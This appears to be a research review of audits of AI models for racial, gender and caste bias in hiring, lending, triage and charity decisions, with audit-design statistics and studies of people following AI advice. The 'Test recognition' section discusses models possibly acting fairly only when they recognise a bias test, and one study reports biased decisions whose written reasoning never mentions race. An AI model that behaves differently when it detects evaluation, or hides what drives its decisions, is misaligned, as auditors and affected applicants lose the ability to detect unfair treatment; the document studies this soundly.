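Applicants with White names got a response 9.65% of the time and those with Black names 6.45%. The difference was about as large as the effect of eight more years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the response rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names.

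Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), sent 83,643 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 large American companies. Most jobs received four pairs of applications, each with one distinctively Black and one distinctively White name, and the researchers left a day or two between pairs so that employers would not notice. About a quarter of applicants with White names got a response, and the rate for Black names was 2.1 percentage points lower. The fifth of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the responses lost by applicants with Black names. The average gender gap was close to zero only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. An audit that pools many employers or jobs can therefore miss discrimination that cancels out in the average.

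These experiments measure the effect of a name, which may differ from the effect of race. A name such as Lakisha might also suggest a poorer family, and random assignment cannot separate race from class when the same name signals both. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little relation between a name's response rate and the typical education of mothers who chose it. Kline and colleagues found no significant differences in response rates between names of the same race and sex. Class is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but it may explain part of it. The results may not hold for Black applicants with less distinctive names, and they cover only the first stage of hiring.

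A language model can judge the same application under two names, whereas an employer would notice the duplicate. Each application then serves as its own control, and thousands of comparisons cost little. But the tester has to supply everything an employer would normally decide, such as the selection criteria and the form of the answer, and these choices can change the result.

### Fourteen models from 2023 to 2026

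Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted the design of Kline and colleagues to test fourteen language models. They wrote 24,024 pairs of profiles for 6,006 real job postings. The profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in the name. They told the model to act as a hiring manager and gave it one profile at a time, along with the job's title, company, location and date. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether it would call the applicant.

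The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023, accepted applications with White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. It accepted only the application with the White name in 953 pairs and only the one with the Black name in 443. Of the thirteen later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four had no significant gap. Two of the nine results would not remain significant after correcting for testing fourteen models. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

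Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training reversed the direction of the bias. That is plausible, but their evidence for 2023 comes from a single model. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists an earlier audit in which Claude 2.0, also from 2023, favoured historically disadvantaged groups, so the reversal may partly be a difference between companies. Gao and colleagues also describe GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap as larger than the one among human employers, for which they cite 1.6 points. However, the headline estimate of Kline and colleagues is 2.1 points, which is practically the same as GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap.

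The net gap understates how many decisions depended on a name. Llama 3.1 8B gave different answers to the two names in 3,643 pairs (15%), but its net gap was only 3 points because most of the differences cancelled out. An applicant who would have got an interview under another name has been treated arbitrarily, even if their group loses nothing overall. A tester should report the share of changed decisions as well as the gap, and run some applications twice under the same name to see how many decisions change even when the name doesn't.

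### Company details and a "top 10%" rule

An employer's prompt usually contains more than a job title. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether the extra details matter. They put different names on real résumés from information technology workers and asked models whether to interview each applicant. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed set of fairness principles, and the researchers averaged the results across them.

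With simple prompts, the gaps were close to zero. The researchers then added Meta's name, a location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With these details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose to interview Black applicants 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White applicants with the same résumés. For the open model Mistral Small 24B, the gap rose from 2 points to 11. When the three commercial models had to reason in writing before answering, the gap disappeared. It returned when the prompt also said to accept only candidates in the top 10%. That test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude 4 Sonnet, because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone.

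Gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points and always favoured Black and female applicants. The gaps changed little when phrases about diversity, a possible cause, were removed from Meta's description of its culture. Every prompt still included instructions against bias, which may have contributed to the gaps.

Neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o found any mention of race or gender in the models' written explanations. Karvonen and Marks also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's group, and its reasoning did not mention race or gender in any of them. A recruiter who read the explanations one at a time would have had no reason to suspect a problem, which became visible only when the researchers compared decisions on the same résumé.

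Removing names would not have been enough either. On anonymised résumés, open models favoured members of alumni groups at two historically Black colleges, Howard University and Morehouse College, over members of similar groups at Georgetown and Emory. A college can suggest more than race, so this comparison isolates the effect of race less well than changing a name does.

Karvonen and Marks also tried to correct the models internally. They compared the numbers a model computes for texts about different groups, and used the average difference as a direction representing race or gender. While the model read a résumé, they shifted its numbers along that direction to the midpoint between the groups. This cut the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. The method requires access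 to a model's internal computations, so an employer that rents a closed model cannot use it.

The exact gaps in the study are a poor guide to current tools because newer models have replaced most of those tested and the prompts lacked detailed job descriptions. But the experiment shows that a model can pass an audit that uses a generic prompt and still fail one that uses the employer's own prompt.

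### Rating, ranking and dividing money

Lukk suggests that audits disagree partly because they require different kinds of answers from models. Of the eight earlier audits Lukk lists, two found that models favoured disadvantaged groups, four found the opposite and two had mixed results. To test this, Lukk wrote 600 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education and gave them to fourteen models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked small groups of appeals, and divided $10,000 among the people in each group.

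When the models rated appeals one at a time, Black applicants scored 0.09 points higher than White applicants, Hispanic applicants 0.06 higher and Asian applicants 0.05 higher. When the models ranked appeals side by side, Asian applicants came 0.067 positions lower than White applicants. Hispanic applicants came 0.044 positions lower, a gap that could be due to chance, and Black applicants had no measurable disadvantage. These differences are all small, and the applicants' explanations mattered far more than their names. People whose troubles had an outside cause received $469 more on average than people who had caused their own.

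Lukk also varied how obvious the comparison was. In a transparent group, the appeals were identical except for the names, and most models gave everyone the same amount. In a disguised group, the appeals described different situations, and Lukk rotated the names among them so that any effect of race would show up over many groups. The average gap between White applicants and applicants of other races was $121 in the disguised groups, compared with $36 in the transparent groups.

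The dollar figures do not fully support Lukk's conclusion that obvious tests understate the gaps that the same models would produce in more realistic tests. The figures are averages of absolute gaps, so a gap in favour of a group cannot cancel a gap against it, and random variation alone produces a positive number once models stop dividing the money equally. Measuring how much of the $121 comes from random variation would require similar groups in which all the names signal the same race.

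### The same question in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, included such groups when they tested whether Lukk's reversal extends to hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to two open models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5, and three commercial ones, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra. For each field, they paired each of 12 unnamed profiles with 40 names, five for each combination of four races and two genders. The models rated each application from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision, and ranked applications in groups of four, with ties allowed.

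The ranking groups came in four kinds:

- the same application under names of four races
- the same application under names from one race and gender, with a different hobby or a comparable neighbourhood
- applications of different quality under names of four races (disguised groups)
- applications of different quality under names from one race and gender (placebo groups)

In the disguised groups, simply comparing average ranks would be misleading if one race happened to get the better applications. Vohra and Ravikiran prevented this with Latin squares, in which every name group appears once in each row and column. The simplest version looks like this.

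| | Strongest application | Second | Third | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Black | White | Hispanic | Asian |
| Group 2 | White | Hispanic | Asian | Black |
| Group 3 | Hispanic | Asian | Black | White |
| Group 4 | Asian | Black | White | Hispanic |

Across the four groups, each race appears once with each quality of application. The researchers balanced the order of presentation in the same way. No single prompt looks like a test of race. If the model treats the names equally, each race should have the same average rank.

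They planned 36 comparisons in advance: four (Black, Hispanic and Asian against White, and women against men) in each of three fields and three answer formats. With that many comparisons, one or two would probably be significant at the usual 5% level by chance, so they used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one no greater than 0.05 × (its place in the order) / *m*. That result and all those before it count as significant. None of the 36 comparisons was significant after the correction.

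The main test was whether Black applicants in hiring did better in ratings than in rankings, as they should have if Lukk's pattern held. The difference between the two formats was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.17. The test was a slightly odd choice, because Lukk had found a ranking penalty for Asian applicants but none for Black applicants.

### What the null result excludes

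A study can fail to find a gap because there is none or because it could not have detected one. For each comparison, Vohra and Ravikiran give the smallest gap that it would have an 80% chance of detecting, which is about 2.8 times the comparison's standard error. The table shows this smallest detectable gap for rankings, next to the results for ratings. Positive numbers indicate a gap in favour of Black applicants over White ones.

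| | Gap in ratings (points, with 95% interval) | Smallest detectable gap in rankings (positions) |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.047 (0.002 to 0.092) | 0.251, later reduced to 0.074 |
| Lending | 0.045 (0.016 to 0.074) | 0.132 |
| Triage | 0.003 (−0.015 to 0.021) | 0.232 |

The ratings in hiring and lending suggest a small preference for Black applicants, equivalent to raising about one application in 21 or 22 by a full point. The lending interval implies a p-value of about 0.002, which would be strong evidence in a study with one comparison. With 36 comparisons, a lone result needs a p-value below 0.0014 to survive correction. The finding that none survived is therefore compatible with a small real effect, as Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge.

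They used equivalence tests to exclude effects of a given size. The tester sets a margin, here the size of Lukk's gaps, and calculates a 90% confidence interval. If the whole interval lies between minus and plus the margin, the data exclude a gap that large. The ratings excluded a gap as large as Lukk's 0.09 points in all three fields, but only narrowly in hiring, where the interval reached 0.084.

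The first round of rankings was too small to exclude a gap of 0.067 positions. After seeing the result, the researchers added 600 disguised groups in hiring to the original 150. The combined estimate was 0.008 positions in favour of Black applicants, and the data excluded a penalty against them of more than 0.052 positions. The researchers did not add groups in lending or triage, so a ranking penalty as large as Lukk's remains possible there. The hiring estimate covers only Black and White names, so it does not exclude the penalty that Lukk found for Asian names.

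Another way to check a test is to add a gap of known size and see whether the analysis recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with the triage rankings. Their analysis estimated an added gap of 0.50 standard deviations as 0.48, and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It estimated gaps of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, but with intervals that included zero. The analysis therefore could not reliably detect a gap in triage as small as Lukk's ranking gap, which is about 0.06 standard deviations. The check also starts from existing rankings, so it does not show whether the models detected the names.

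The researchers also ran Lukk's own appeals through the five models. Both gaps went in the same direction as before, but neither was statistically significant. Something about the charity appeals may produce the reversal, or the five models may differ from Lukk's fourteen. Lukk's ranking instructions may matter too, because Vohra and Ravikiran say earlier side-by-side audits forced a strict order while theirs allowed ties.

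The study is also limited because it used only twelve profiles per field, all synthetic. The prompts were a few sentences long and had no company details or selection rule like those Karvonen and Marks added. The researchers turned reasoning off for every model except Gemini, which does not allow this. When they turned it on for two models in hiring, the rating gap fell from 0.075 points to 0.009, so a tool that reasons could have a smaller gap than the main results suggest.

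An audit can easily create a gap of its own, as an extra experiment on wording shows. A fault in the schedule gave the Black names weaker applications. Under the original wording, those applications had scored 2.96 on average, and the ones with White names 3.39. With one reworded instruction, Black applicants scored 0.42 points lower on average than White applicants. When the researchers compared ratings of the same applications under both wordings, the new wording had almost no effect on the gap. A tester who draws a small sample from a balanced design should check that the sample is also balanced.

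### Test recognition

Test recognition means that a model identifies a request as a test rather than real use. A model may treat groups equally only when it recognises a test for bias. Lukk offers this as one explanation for why models divided money equally in transparent groups, along with the simpler one that people with identical needs should get identical amounts. To support the first explanation, Lukk notes that models rarely divided money equally when the appeals differed only in the cause of the need. But the cause of a need, unlike a name, is arguably relevant to who should get help.

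Vohra and Ravikiran's hobby groups provide a better comparison, because a hobby is as irrelevant as a name. They also showed the models the earlier requests in a new session and asked what the requests were for. One version of the question was multiple choice, with "a test of fairness or demographic bias" as one of five options, and the other was open-ended.

| What the request contained | All four tied | Called a fairness test, multiple choice | Called a fairness test, own words |
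|---|---|---|---|
| Same application, four races | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Same application, different hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Different applications, four races | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Different applications, one race and gender | 0% | 74% | 5% |
| A single application | – | 50% | 0% |

The models tied otherwise identical applications whether the names or the hobbies differed, so the ties are not evidence that the models were hiding a racial preference. They are not evidence that the models had no such preference either, since the instructions allowed ties and a tie is the sensible answer for applications with the same content. The experiment cannot separate the effect of recognising a test from the effect of identical content, because the two always occurred together.

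The results for disguised groups depended heavily on the question format, as they did in medical triage when models had to choose a letter. With multiple choice, models called 70% of disguised groups fairness tests, but they also gave that answer for 74% of the placebo groups, which contained no comparison between races. The list of options probably suggested the answer. When the models answered in their own words, they rarely mentioned fairness, but a model might suspect a test without saying so. Vohra and Ravikiran treat the two rates as upper and lower limits on how often models suspected a test. A simple keyword search classified the free answers, and nobody checked its accuracy.

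A model's later description of a request also does not show what affected its original decision. Testers should use disguised groups or single applications, which the models seldom described as tests unless prompted, and should include placebo groups whenever they measure whether models recognize a test.

### The advantage of a place in the list

In Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised groups, being listed first raised an application's rank by 0.11 positions on average. This advantage was 0.09 standard deviations, compared with 0.05 for the largest gap between demographic groups. These estimates are too uncertain to show that position mattered more than names, but an audit that always listed White applicants first could easily have mistaken one effect for the other.

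Whether earlier or later applicants have the advantage depends on the model. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four open models in an experimental résumé screener, using job descriptions from the Indian labour market, and found that all four favoured résumés that came later. When two résumés differed in quality, all four models picked the stronger one more often if it came second. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Nemotron 3 Ultra picked it less than half the time when it came first, although some of their other answers may have been ties. In lists of four, the strongest résumé was most likely to be picked when it came last. An employer that lists applicants in order of arrival could therefore be rewarding them for applying early or late.

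### Six forms of answer in an Indian audit

Roy and colleagues compared six ways of asking a model to judge résumés: a yes-or-no decision, a rating from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two résumés and a ranking of four. They wrote 210 résumés for 14 jobs in fields such as medicine, law and education. They removed one to three required qualifications from a base résumé or added preferred ones, following the method of Castleman and colleagues. Fifteen people with experience in these fields agreed with the intended order in about 80% of their judgements.

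The table shows the number of jobs, out of 14, for which a model's average judgement fell after the résumé lost three required qualifications.

| | Yes or no | 1 to 5 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 5 | 10 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 11 | 13 | 14 |

If removing three required qualifications hardly changes a model's yes-or-no decisions, changing a name is unlikely to change them either, even if it changes the scores the model gives. A yes-or-no audit of Nemotron could therefore find no gap, while an employer that ranked applicants by its scores might still discriminate. An audit of scores could also find a gap that has no effect at an employer that uses only yes-or-no decisions and gets the same answer for everyone.

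To test for discrimination by caste, the researchers gave each résumé 80 names. Half had surnames associated with the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that the Indian constitution protects, and half had other surnames. They found no significant difference in scores between the two sets of names. They give examples of large individual differences, such as scores of 55 and 78 for two women with the same weakened résumé. But they looked for these examples afterwards and found them in both directions, and some large differences will arise by chance among so many scores.

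A parallel test with names common in the United States had a different result. Roy and colleagues compared ten combinations of ethnic group and gender, and 29 comparisons were significant after correction, all of them for Nemotron. For one surgeon's résumé, Nemotron's median score was 78 under Hispanic men's names and 85 under South Asian women's names. The paper's introduction reports little or no bias in any of the models, which understates the gaps in Nemotron's scores that an employer choosing among the four models would need to know about.

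### Comparing the five audits

| | Models | Form of answer | Context in the prompt | Main result for race or caste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 14, from 2023 to 2026 | Yes or no | Job title, company, place and date | One 2023 model favoured White names; later models favoured Black names or neither |
| Karvonen and Marks | Models from 2024 and 2025 | Yes or no, with or without reasoning | Company culture, "top 10%" rule, instructions against bias | Gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black applicants |
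| Lukk | 14, mostly from 2025 and 2026 | Rating, ranking, sums of money | Minimal | Ratings slightly favoured minorities; rankings slightly disfavoured Asian applicants |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | 5, from 2026 | Rating, yes or no, ranking | Minimal | No gap survived correction; ratings slightly favoured Black applicants |
| Roy and colleagues | 4 open models | Score from 0 to 100 | Job description | No caste gap; gaps between American name groups in one model |

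The audits differ in too many ways to show which difference matters most, but some of their apparent conflicts are easy to reconcile. In Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring audit, the models' acceptance rates for Black and White names differed by only 0.2 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks also found gaps near zero with short prompts, and found large gaps only when they added details about the company. The most useful next experiment would be to run Vohra and Ravikiran's design on current models with company details added, which nobody has done yet.

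None of the audits found a general penalty for Black names among newer models, and where they found a gap, it usually favored Black names. Other groups may still face penalties, as Asian and possibly Hispanic applicants did in Lukk's rankings. The finding about Black names also may not hold for other signals of race. Lukk cites research in which models associated African Americans with far more negative traits when the signal was dialect instead of an explicit mention of race. An audit that changes only the name will miss the effect of dialect in applicants' cover letters and patients' messages.

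### Designing an audit

An employer should begin with its live prompt, including the company description, the selection rule and any instruction against bias. The main test should use the same form of answer as the tool, because that answer affects applicants. A second form, such as the score behind a yes-or-no decision, can reveal a preference that would matter if the employer later changed its threshold. If the tool compares applicants, the audit should use disguised groups and present each group in several orders, so that every applicant appears in every position equally often.

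Ordinary software should insert the names, because a language model that rewrites the whole résumé for each group may also change the apparent qualifications. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) warns of this risk and describes an audit method developed at the staffing company ManpowerGroup. In the paper's demonstration, even the neutral baseline produced a borderline warning on one measure. Placebo comparisons between names from the same group would show how often an audit raises such warnings when there is no difference to find.

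The employer can test whether the audit detects a disparity by removing one minor qualification from the applications with a particular set of names. If the audit misses the resulting drop, either the sample is too small or the form of answer is too coarse. This tests more of the process than adding a disparity to the finished rankings. It does not show whether the model associates the names with the intended groups, so the tester should ask the model in a separate session which group it associates with each name, as Bertrand and Mullainathan asked people in Chicago.

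The employer should decide how small a gap the audit has to detect before choosing the number of applications. For yes-or-no decisions on matched pairs,

smallest detectable gap ≈ 2.8 × √(share of pairs in which the two decisions differ / number of pairs).

If decisions differ in 5% of pairs, a test with 100 pairs can detect a gap of about 6 percentage points, and one with 1,000 pairs can detect a gap of about 2. Detecting a gap of 1 point takes roughly 4,000 pairs. These figures assume the pairs are independent, so 1,000 pairs of names on the same ten résumés would provide much less information than 1,000 independent pairs.

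When places are scarce, even a small difference in scores can matter. Suppose two groups' scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, and one group's average is 0.2 standard deviations lower. A threshold that selects 5% of the lower-scoring group selects about 7.4% of the other, a selection-rate ratio of 0.67. An audit that can detect only gaps larger than 0.2 standard deviations could therefore miss the difference in a tool that fails the four-fifths rule. Any audit that finds no significant difference should report the smallest gap it could have detected, for each kind of job as well as overall.

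## People who act on the model's output

In most of these systems, a person sees the model's output before anything happens to the patient or applicant. The accuracy of the final decisions depends partly on what happens when the person and the model disagree, so it can't be calculated from their separate accuracies alone.

Suppose a triage nurse sorts 80% of patients correctly without help, the tool sorts 90% correctly, and their errors are independent. Both are right about 72% of patients and both are wrong about 2%. Only the tool is right about 18%, and only the nurse about 8%. A nurse who always sided with whichever was right would reach 98%, and one who always chose the wrong side would fall to 72%. In general,

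change in the person's accuracy = (share of cases where only the model is right × how often the person then switches) − (share where only the person is right × how often the person then switches).

A nurse who switched to the tool's answer in half of all disagreements would gain 9 points and lose 4, reaching 85%, which is better than the nurse alone but worse than the tool alone. If the tool's errors all fell on patients whom the nurse also gets wrong, the pair could not exceed 90% even with perfect judgement about when to switch.

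### Testing people with correct and wrong advice

To measure how people respond to advice, the hospital can use past cases with reliable reference answers. Each nurse judges a set of these cases, each randomly shown with no advice, a correct recommendation or a wrong one. The wrong recommendations should be mistakes the tool has made, since invented ones may be easier to spot. They should also be about as rare as in real use, because nurses who see a wrong recommendation in every third case may stop trusting the tool.

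The experiment measures the share of wrong recommendations that people follow (the wrong-advice acceptance rate) and the share of correct recommendations that they override (the correct-advice rejection rate). In an invented example, two nurses each see 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 950 are correct.

| | Nurse A | Nurse B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations followed | 855 of 950 | 895 of 950 |
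| Wrong recommendations followed | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Overall agreement with the tool | 90% | 90% |
| Correct-advice rejection rate | 10% | 6% |
| Wrong-advice acceptance rate | 90% | 10% |
| Correct final decisions | 860 | 940 |

A manager who saw only the agreement rate could not tell these nurses apart, although B catches 45 of the tool's 50 errors and A catches 5. B also overrides 55 correct recommendations, so the tool alone would have made more correct decisions (950) than either nurse. B's review may still be worth having if the errors B catches are missed emergencies and the errors B introduces are false alarms.

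*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind with 125 non-profit caseworkers in Los Angeles who help people apply for food benefits. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot, whose accuracy the researchers set at one of ten levels from 53% to 100%. The table covers the 35 questions for which at least some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion.

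| Questions | No advice | Correct advice | Wrong advice | Break-even accuracy of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 easy | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| 11 medium | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| 20 hard | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% | 36% |

The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of suggestions that must be correct for the chatbot to do no harm on average, or (no advice − wrong advice) / (correct advice − wrong advice). On hard questions, even a bad chatbot helps, because the caseworkers got few of them right without advice. On easy questions, it has to be right more than four times in five. The figure for easy questions is uncertain because it comes from only four questions, which the researchers classed as easy because the control group had done well on them, and some of that success may have been luck. But it suggests that an organisation should check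 a tool's accuracy on routine cases separately, even if it bought the tool for difficult ones.

Caseworkers given wrong advice gave wrong answers 81% of the time, compared with 62% for the control group, which received no advice. Without the control group, the 81% figure would look like near-total deference to the advice.

Caseworkers also rejected much correct advice. They answered 27% of these questions wrongly even though the chatbot had shown them the correct answer, and those with nearly perfect chatbots (96% to 100% accurate) averaged only 76% over the whole test. Gosciak and colleagues attribute this to a lack of trust. The caseworkers couldn't tell good chatbots from bad ones. The correlation between a chatbot's accuracy and their estimate of it was 0.04, and they agreed with poor chatbots about as often as with good ones. However, the researchers had asked them not to look anything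 up. A caseworker with a policy manual might do better, though a busy one might not consult it. More than a third of participants also failed a check on whether they were reading the instructions.

### The public and medical chatbots

When members of the public use a model, they also decide what to tell it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial that Raman and colleagues reanalysed, in which the models alone identified the condition 95% of the time and people using them did so 34% of the time. The researchers, who had published their plan in advance, gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom written scenarios to treat as their own, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants listed possible conditions and chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to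 calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, which used whatever it would normally use at home, mostly internet searches and personal knowledge.

The models alone chose the right course of action 56% of the time. People using them did so in less than 45% of cases, about as often as the control group. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people using a model.

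The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users left out information. The researchers read 30 transcripts closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message was incomplete, and the user added more symptoms later in only 7 of those. Users also dropped many of the models' correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users listed 1.3, of which 39% were correct, so they chose among the suggestions hardly better than at random. Some of the loss comes from the scoring, which required only one relevant condition and so favoured longer lists.

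These findings fit the estimate by Raman and colleagues that about half of the drop happens during the conversation and half afterwards. They attribute the first half to "task assumptions", which a more realistic benchmark can fix, and the second to "outcome assumptions", which testers can check only by observing what people do. They therefore propose testing in stages, starting with a benchmark, then a small sample of real conversations, and then an experiment on whichever assumptions about behaviour matter most. Asking users for their opinions can't replace that experiment. In another study they discuss, health workers liked the notes they wrote with a model's help, but the model didn't improve their choice of which patients to test for conditions such as malaria.

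Simulated patients are no substitute for real participants either. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, but their scores on individual scenarios were unrelated to those of real people. Their choices also varied far too little. In 26 of 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did.

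The three models date from 2024, and the participants were playing a role rather than worrying about their own health. Newer models may do better if they ask better questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) proposes scoring whether a model asks the key questions before it gives advice. It cites a classic study of 80 outpatients in which the referral letter and the doctor's questions were enough to reach the final diagnosis in 66 cases. But even if a model asks perfect questions, it can still lose half its advantage when users ignore its answer.

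### Biased recommendations to people choosing applicants

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people correct a model that favours one race. They recruited 575 US residents online and had usable data from 528, most of whom had at least a little experience of hiring or managing people. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two of the applicants were White, two were Black, Hispanic or Asian, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. The researchers had checked that the four qualified applicants looked about equally good, and they signalled race through names and student or community groups. Anyone who picked three qualified applicants had to choose either two White applicants and one of the others, or one White applicant and two of the others.

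Each participant first chose without advice, then saw neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations in random order. The researchers simulated all the recommendations, but based the moderate bias on how three language models had ranked résumés. The table shows how often participants chose mostly White candidates.

| Recommendations | Recommended in favour of White applicants | White majority chosen, high-paid jobs | White majority chosen, low-paid jobs |
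|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards White applicants | 74–77% | 75% | 70% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 24–26% | 25% | 23% |
| Only White applicants | 100% | 90% | 85% |
| Only the other group | 0% | 9% | 14% |

Under moderate bias, participants' choices differed from the recommendations by no more than chance could explain, but they resisted slightly when the bias was total. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor were influenced. For high-paid jobs, they were about 45 points less likely to choose a White majority when the model recommended only the other group than when they had no advice.

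This experiment doesn't show that people will follow a biased model against their own judgement. The four applicants were deliberately made equally qualified, so following the advice didn't mean choosing a weaker one, and a participant who saw one batch had little way of knowing that the model was biased. Measuring the wrong-advice acceptance rate would require an experiment in which the model recommends the weaker applicant. But real shortlists contain many near-equal applicants around the cut-off, where this kind of influence would do most harm. An employer can't rely on recruiters to notice a bias that only shows up across hundreds of decisions.

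Half the participants took a test of unconscious racial associations before choosing applicants, as some employers' bias training requires. Wilson and colleagues report that taking the test shifted choices by about 13% towards applicants who defied stereotypes about race and status. None of the direct comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that training would help.

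### Explanations and citations

Gosciak and colleagues suggest showing caseworkers word-for-word citations from policy documents so they can check a chatbot's answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examines what doctors do with such citations. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 written questions. They then saw an answer from a system that searches guidelines and textbooks, judged whether each cited source supported it, and could change their own answer.

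Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Chanda and colleagues then looked only at cases where the advice could have helped or harmed.

| | All cases | At least one citation judged supportive | None judged supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, system right: doctor switched to the right answer | 64% of 171 | 77% of 121 | 34% of 50 |
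| Doctor right, system wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 65% of 48 | 35% of 23 | 92% of 25 |

When the system was wrong but its citations looked convincing, doctors gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. The sources often covered the right subject but did not show that the answer was correct. A doctor who found the right disease and drug in a textbook extract could reasonably think the answer had been checked.

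The study does not prove that the citations caused this. The doctors themselves rated the citations, and one who already found an answer persuasive may have rated its sources more generously. All participants saw citations, so there was no comparison group without them, and 23 cases is a small number. To settle the question, researchers would have to randomly assign supportive, merely relevant and contradictory sources to both right and wrong answers. Until then, a hospital should not count citations or written reasons as a safety feature unless its own test shows that they reduce acceptance of wrong advice.

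Training doctors about AI may not stop them from following its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, compared trained doctors who could consult error-free advice from a language model with others whose advice contained deliberate mistakes. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the mistakes affected three of the six cases, and average accuracy was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice. If the whole difference came from those three cases, accuracy on them was about 23 percentage points lower with the flawed advice. Both groups had access to advice, so the result doesn't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

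### A trial in which advice helped

The best evidence that people can use a model well comes from a child protection study of a conventional statistical model. In *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), teams of about five social workers decided which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random selection of the 4,681 cases, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child would enter foster care within two years. Teams did not have to use the score, but they did in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

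Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of families with or without scores. They visited the children with the highest scores no more often than they did without the tool. Their notes suggest that the score saved them from piecing together a family's history and left more time to consider what had changed and who now lived in the home. Grimon and Mills estimate that the score alone would have done worse than the teams with the score, but they could not test this directly because the law did not allow a group without human decisions.

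The teams had three advantages over the participants in the other experiments: they had information that the model lacked, such as the details of the latest allegation, they knew what the score was based on, and they discussed each case together. The trial covered only one county, and a team would have less information of its own if a language model also read the allegation. The trial also shows a limit of the two advice rates. The benefit came partly from decisions that departed from the score, so measuring only how often workers followed it would have missed the improvement.

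### Human review as a safeguard

Organisations often answer criticism of a tool by saying that a person reviews its output, as the Department of Veterans Affairs did about its flagged contracts. Whether the review protects anyone depends on the conditions the reviewer works under.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that review turns into rubber-stamping when reviewers have to get through many cases. That is plausible, but these experiments hardly test it. Wilson and colleagues gave everyone the same four minutes, so their results can't show whether more time would have helped. The hospital could find out by randomly varying the time nurses have per patient and comparing how often they accept wrong advice.

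The order of cases can also influence reviewers. In a queue sorted by risk, a patient's position acts as a recommendation even if the software hides the score. Over their 45 questions, the caseworkers in Los Angeles answered faster and faster but followed the chatbot about as often at the end as at the start. Those questions were not sorted by risk, so the experiment provides little evidence about ranked queues. A tester can show the same cases to some reviewers in ranked order and to others in random order, and compare their verdicts on each case.

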